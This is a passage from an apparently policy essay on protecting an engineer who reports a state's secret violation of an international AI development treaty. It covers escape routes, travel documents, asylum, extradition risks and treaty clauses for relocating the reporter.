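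| Transit centre | If its host issues a card | No | To the centre's host | Up to six months |
| Inspectorate's travel document | Yes | Yes | To the states in the annex | No |

None of these arrangements gives the engineer a new nationality. The best combination is probably a temporary stay in B, a travel document from B and a pledged place in C. The certificate costs little, so the inspectorate should issue one as well.

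### From first contact to permanent residence

Suppose A, B and C have joined a treaty with those clauses, and another state, E, has also pledged places. The engineer still works in A.

A can try to stop the engineer as early as the first message, by blocking or watching the channel. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, may be good enough for employees whose government does not watch them closely.

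A protection officer at the inspectorate replies and asks about the engineer's family and passports before asking for more evidence. The inspectors agree not to question A about the project until the engineer has left. The delay could be harmful if the project is close to producing something dangerous, so the officer may have only days to arrange the departure.

The inspectorate has the least influence over the engineer's departure. A can refuse permission to leave, take the passport or arrest the engineer at the airport. The treaty might oblige A to let reporters go, but anyone who claimed that right at the airport would be identifying themselves as a reporter. The engineer is safer leaving on an ordinary passport, as if for a holiday, while A suspects nothing. A may also hold back the family, for example by not letting staff on secret projects travel abroad with their children. The engineer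 then has to decide whether to go alone, and the inspectorate should not push for either choice.

If the flight connects through D, which has not joined the treaty, D could detain the engineer at A's request. The inspectorate should pay for a direct flight or find a connection through a member state.

B can block the journey by withholding a visa, or refuse entry on arrival. A visa sticker in the passport would alert A's border police, so B's vetted office should authorize the entry electronically and tell B's border officers only that this traveller may come in. If B withdraws the authorization, the engineer can ask for asylum at the airport, and B must respect non-refoulement.

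The engineer stays in B with a residence card and the inspectorate's certificate during several weeks of interviews. By then A has noticed the engineer's absence, and it cancels the passport and requests extradition. B could agree, or quietly start expelling the engineer on other grounds. The treaty should forbid B to send a reporter to A, and should guarantee a hearing before any removal.

Because the old passport is useless, the inspectorate asks B for a travel document. B could stall, or issue one without the right of return. If B misses the seven-day limit, the inspectorate can complain of a clear breach. If B still refuses, the inspectorate can ask E to issue the document, because the clause applies to every party.

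Meanwhile the inspectorate sends C a confidential file. C can reject the engineer on security grounds, and the file would then go to E. Suppose C accepts the engineer after three months of checks and puts a visa in B's document. An officer at C's border could still turn the engineer away, but the engineer could go back to B and try again.

C will probably give the engineer a temporary permit first. C's last chance to stop the engineer from settling comes when that permit is due to become permanent, perhaps two years later. The treaty should make the permit permanent automatically unless the engineer has committed a serious crime in C. B's duty to readmit the engineer should last until the engineer holds both the permanent permit and a travel document from C.

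States have ten chances to stop this journey. A has three, D has one, and B and C have three each. A treaty can make each refusal by B or C a breach and can name E as a reserve. It can do much less about A, because a government that is already hiding a violation is unlikely to respect a reporter's right to leave.

### When state A is a great power

If A is powerful, it could threaten B and C as well as the engineer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states have historically not requested formal challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They therefore want unusual computing data to trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

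Similarly, the head of the inspectorate should be able to start the protection process alone, and the governing council should see only the number of cases and their cost. If the council had to approve each relocation, A or its allies would learn the protected person's name and could delay the vote.

A's main rival might be the state most willing to take the engineer. If A were China, the United States would have the motive to offer a home and the strength to resist pressure, and vice versa. But A would then call the engineer a spy, and other governments might believe it. The evidence would be more persuasive if the engineer lived in a smaller state with no stake in the rivalry. The inspectorate should try such states first and turn to the rival as a last resort, because the engineer's survival matters more than the credibility of the evidence.

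### When state A is also the host

The plan above depends heavily on B, so it fails if A and B are the same state. The Shanghai organization shows that a major AI power can host an intergovernmental AI body, although that body has no known inspection role. An engineer could walk into an inspectorate's building in such a country but would then be stuck there, because A would control the street outside, the visas, the residence cards and the airport.

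Appointing the engineer as an expert on mission might prevent an arrest for a while, but it would not provide a way out of the country.

The founders should therefore set up a second office in another state, with its own headquarters agreement and the same clause on reporters. The protection staff and their files should be there from the start. Moving them once the host came under suspicion would be too late, because the host could already have people inside the main building.

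### When state C changes government

Suppose the engineer still has a temporary permit when C elects a government that wants better relations with A. The new government could refuse to renew the permit, much as Niger revoked the permits of the Rwandans it had agreed to accept. The engineer would have to move again, but would not be stranded if they had a notice period, valid papers and a place waiting in E.

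C might also leave the treaty. MIRI's agreement requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, which gives the inspectorate time to act, but it has no provision for reporters whom the departing state has already admitted. A better text would keep C's duties to those people in force after C leaves.

The best protection is probably status under C's own law. If the engineer holds a permanent permit that C's courts can defend, a new minister cannot cancel it by letter alone. Citizenship would be better, and C could shorten the usual waiting period for reporters. Neither helps much if the new government also controls the courts.

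### When A charges the engineer with stealing secrets

A will probably accuse the engineer of theft, and may have evidence. Article X of MIRI's agreement forbids criminal action in retaliation for a report, but A would answer that it was prosecuting the theft of files and had no objection to the report.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the two sides agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose. A whistleblower could describe a violation at a high level and share information that helps inspectors investigate, but could send out models, data or code only through technology that keeps the contents confidential.

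States have good reason to want this limit, because a copied model could be valuable to a competitor and dangerous if misused. Few governments would sign a treaty that let employees take one home. But a strict limit could leave the engineer unable to prove their account. The treaty could reasonably protect the copying of ordinary records, such as electricity bills, chip inventories and photographs of the site, but not models or training code. An engineer who wanted inspectors to see the code could tell them where to find it.

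Someone has to decide which side of the limit a particular file falls on. The head of the inspectorate could certify that the engineer acted in order to report, and C's courts could treat the certificate as correct unless there was compelling evidence against it. This would follow the International Court of Justice's approach in the Cumaraswamy case. If the engineer had also sold files to a company, C could itself try the engineer for the sale, but it should not extradite the engineer to A, whose courts might add a much longer sentence for the report.

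### Should the inspectorate or a state issue the travel document?

The most obvious argument for a document from the inspectorate is speed, but it holds only if other states have already agreed to accept the document. The inspectorate's staff will already have checked who the engineer is and could print a booklet that afternoon, while B's passport office may need a week even with a willing minister. Getting other states to agree could take years. The UN issued its first document for a Namibian more than three years after the first applications.

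Neutrality is a better argument. If B gives a travel document to A's most wanted engineer, A may treat that as a hostile act. If the inspectorate issues the document, B can say it is only keeping a promise it made to every party. This may matter a good deal to a small host with a powerful neighbour. But B would still be sheltering the engineer, and A would probably be angry about that regardless of who issued the document.

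There are secrecy arguments both for and against having the inspectorate issue the booklet. The inspectorate could keep the engineer's name out of B's national passport database, where hundreds of officials might be able to find it. But the booklet would reveal the engineer's link to the inspectorate. B's standard document for foreigners would not, and B could restrict access to the engineer's file in its database.

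A state-issued document is clearly better than the inspectorate's booklet for acceptance and return, because border officers and airline systems already recognize B's documents and B can readmit the holder. A state willing to promise to readmit holders of the inspectorate's booklet could usually issue the document itself.

A state is also easier to hold accountable. If B wrongly refuses or cancels a document, the engineer can normally go to court in B. An international organization usually has immunity from such lawsuits, so the engineer might have no way to challenge an inspectorate that cancelled the booklet by mistake. The inspectorate would need an independent panel that could overrule its director within days. The panel would also have to hear complaints from states, for example that the inspectorate had given a booklet to someone wanted for murder.

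B should therefore issue the engineer's document, and the treaty should oblige several other states to issue one if B will not. The inspectorate's own booklet is worth having in reserve for the rare case in which the host is the violator and other governments are willing to admit a reporter but afraid to issue the papers themselves. The founders should settle the booklet's design, its acceptance and at least two return states in the treaty, because no government will want to negotiate these once A is looking for the engineer.
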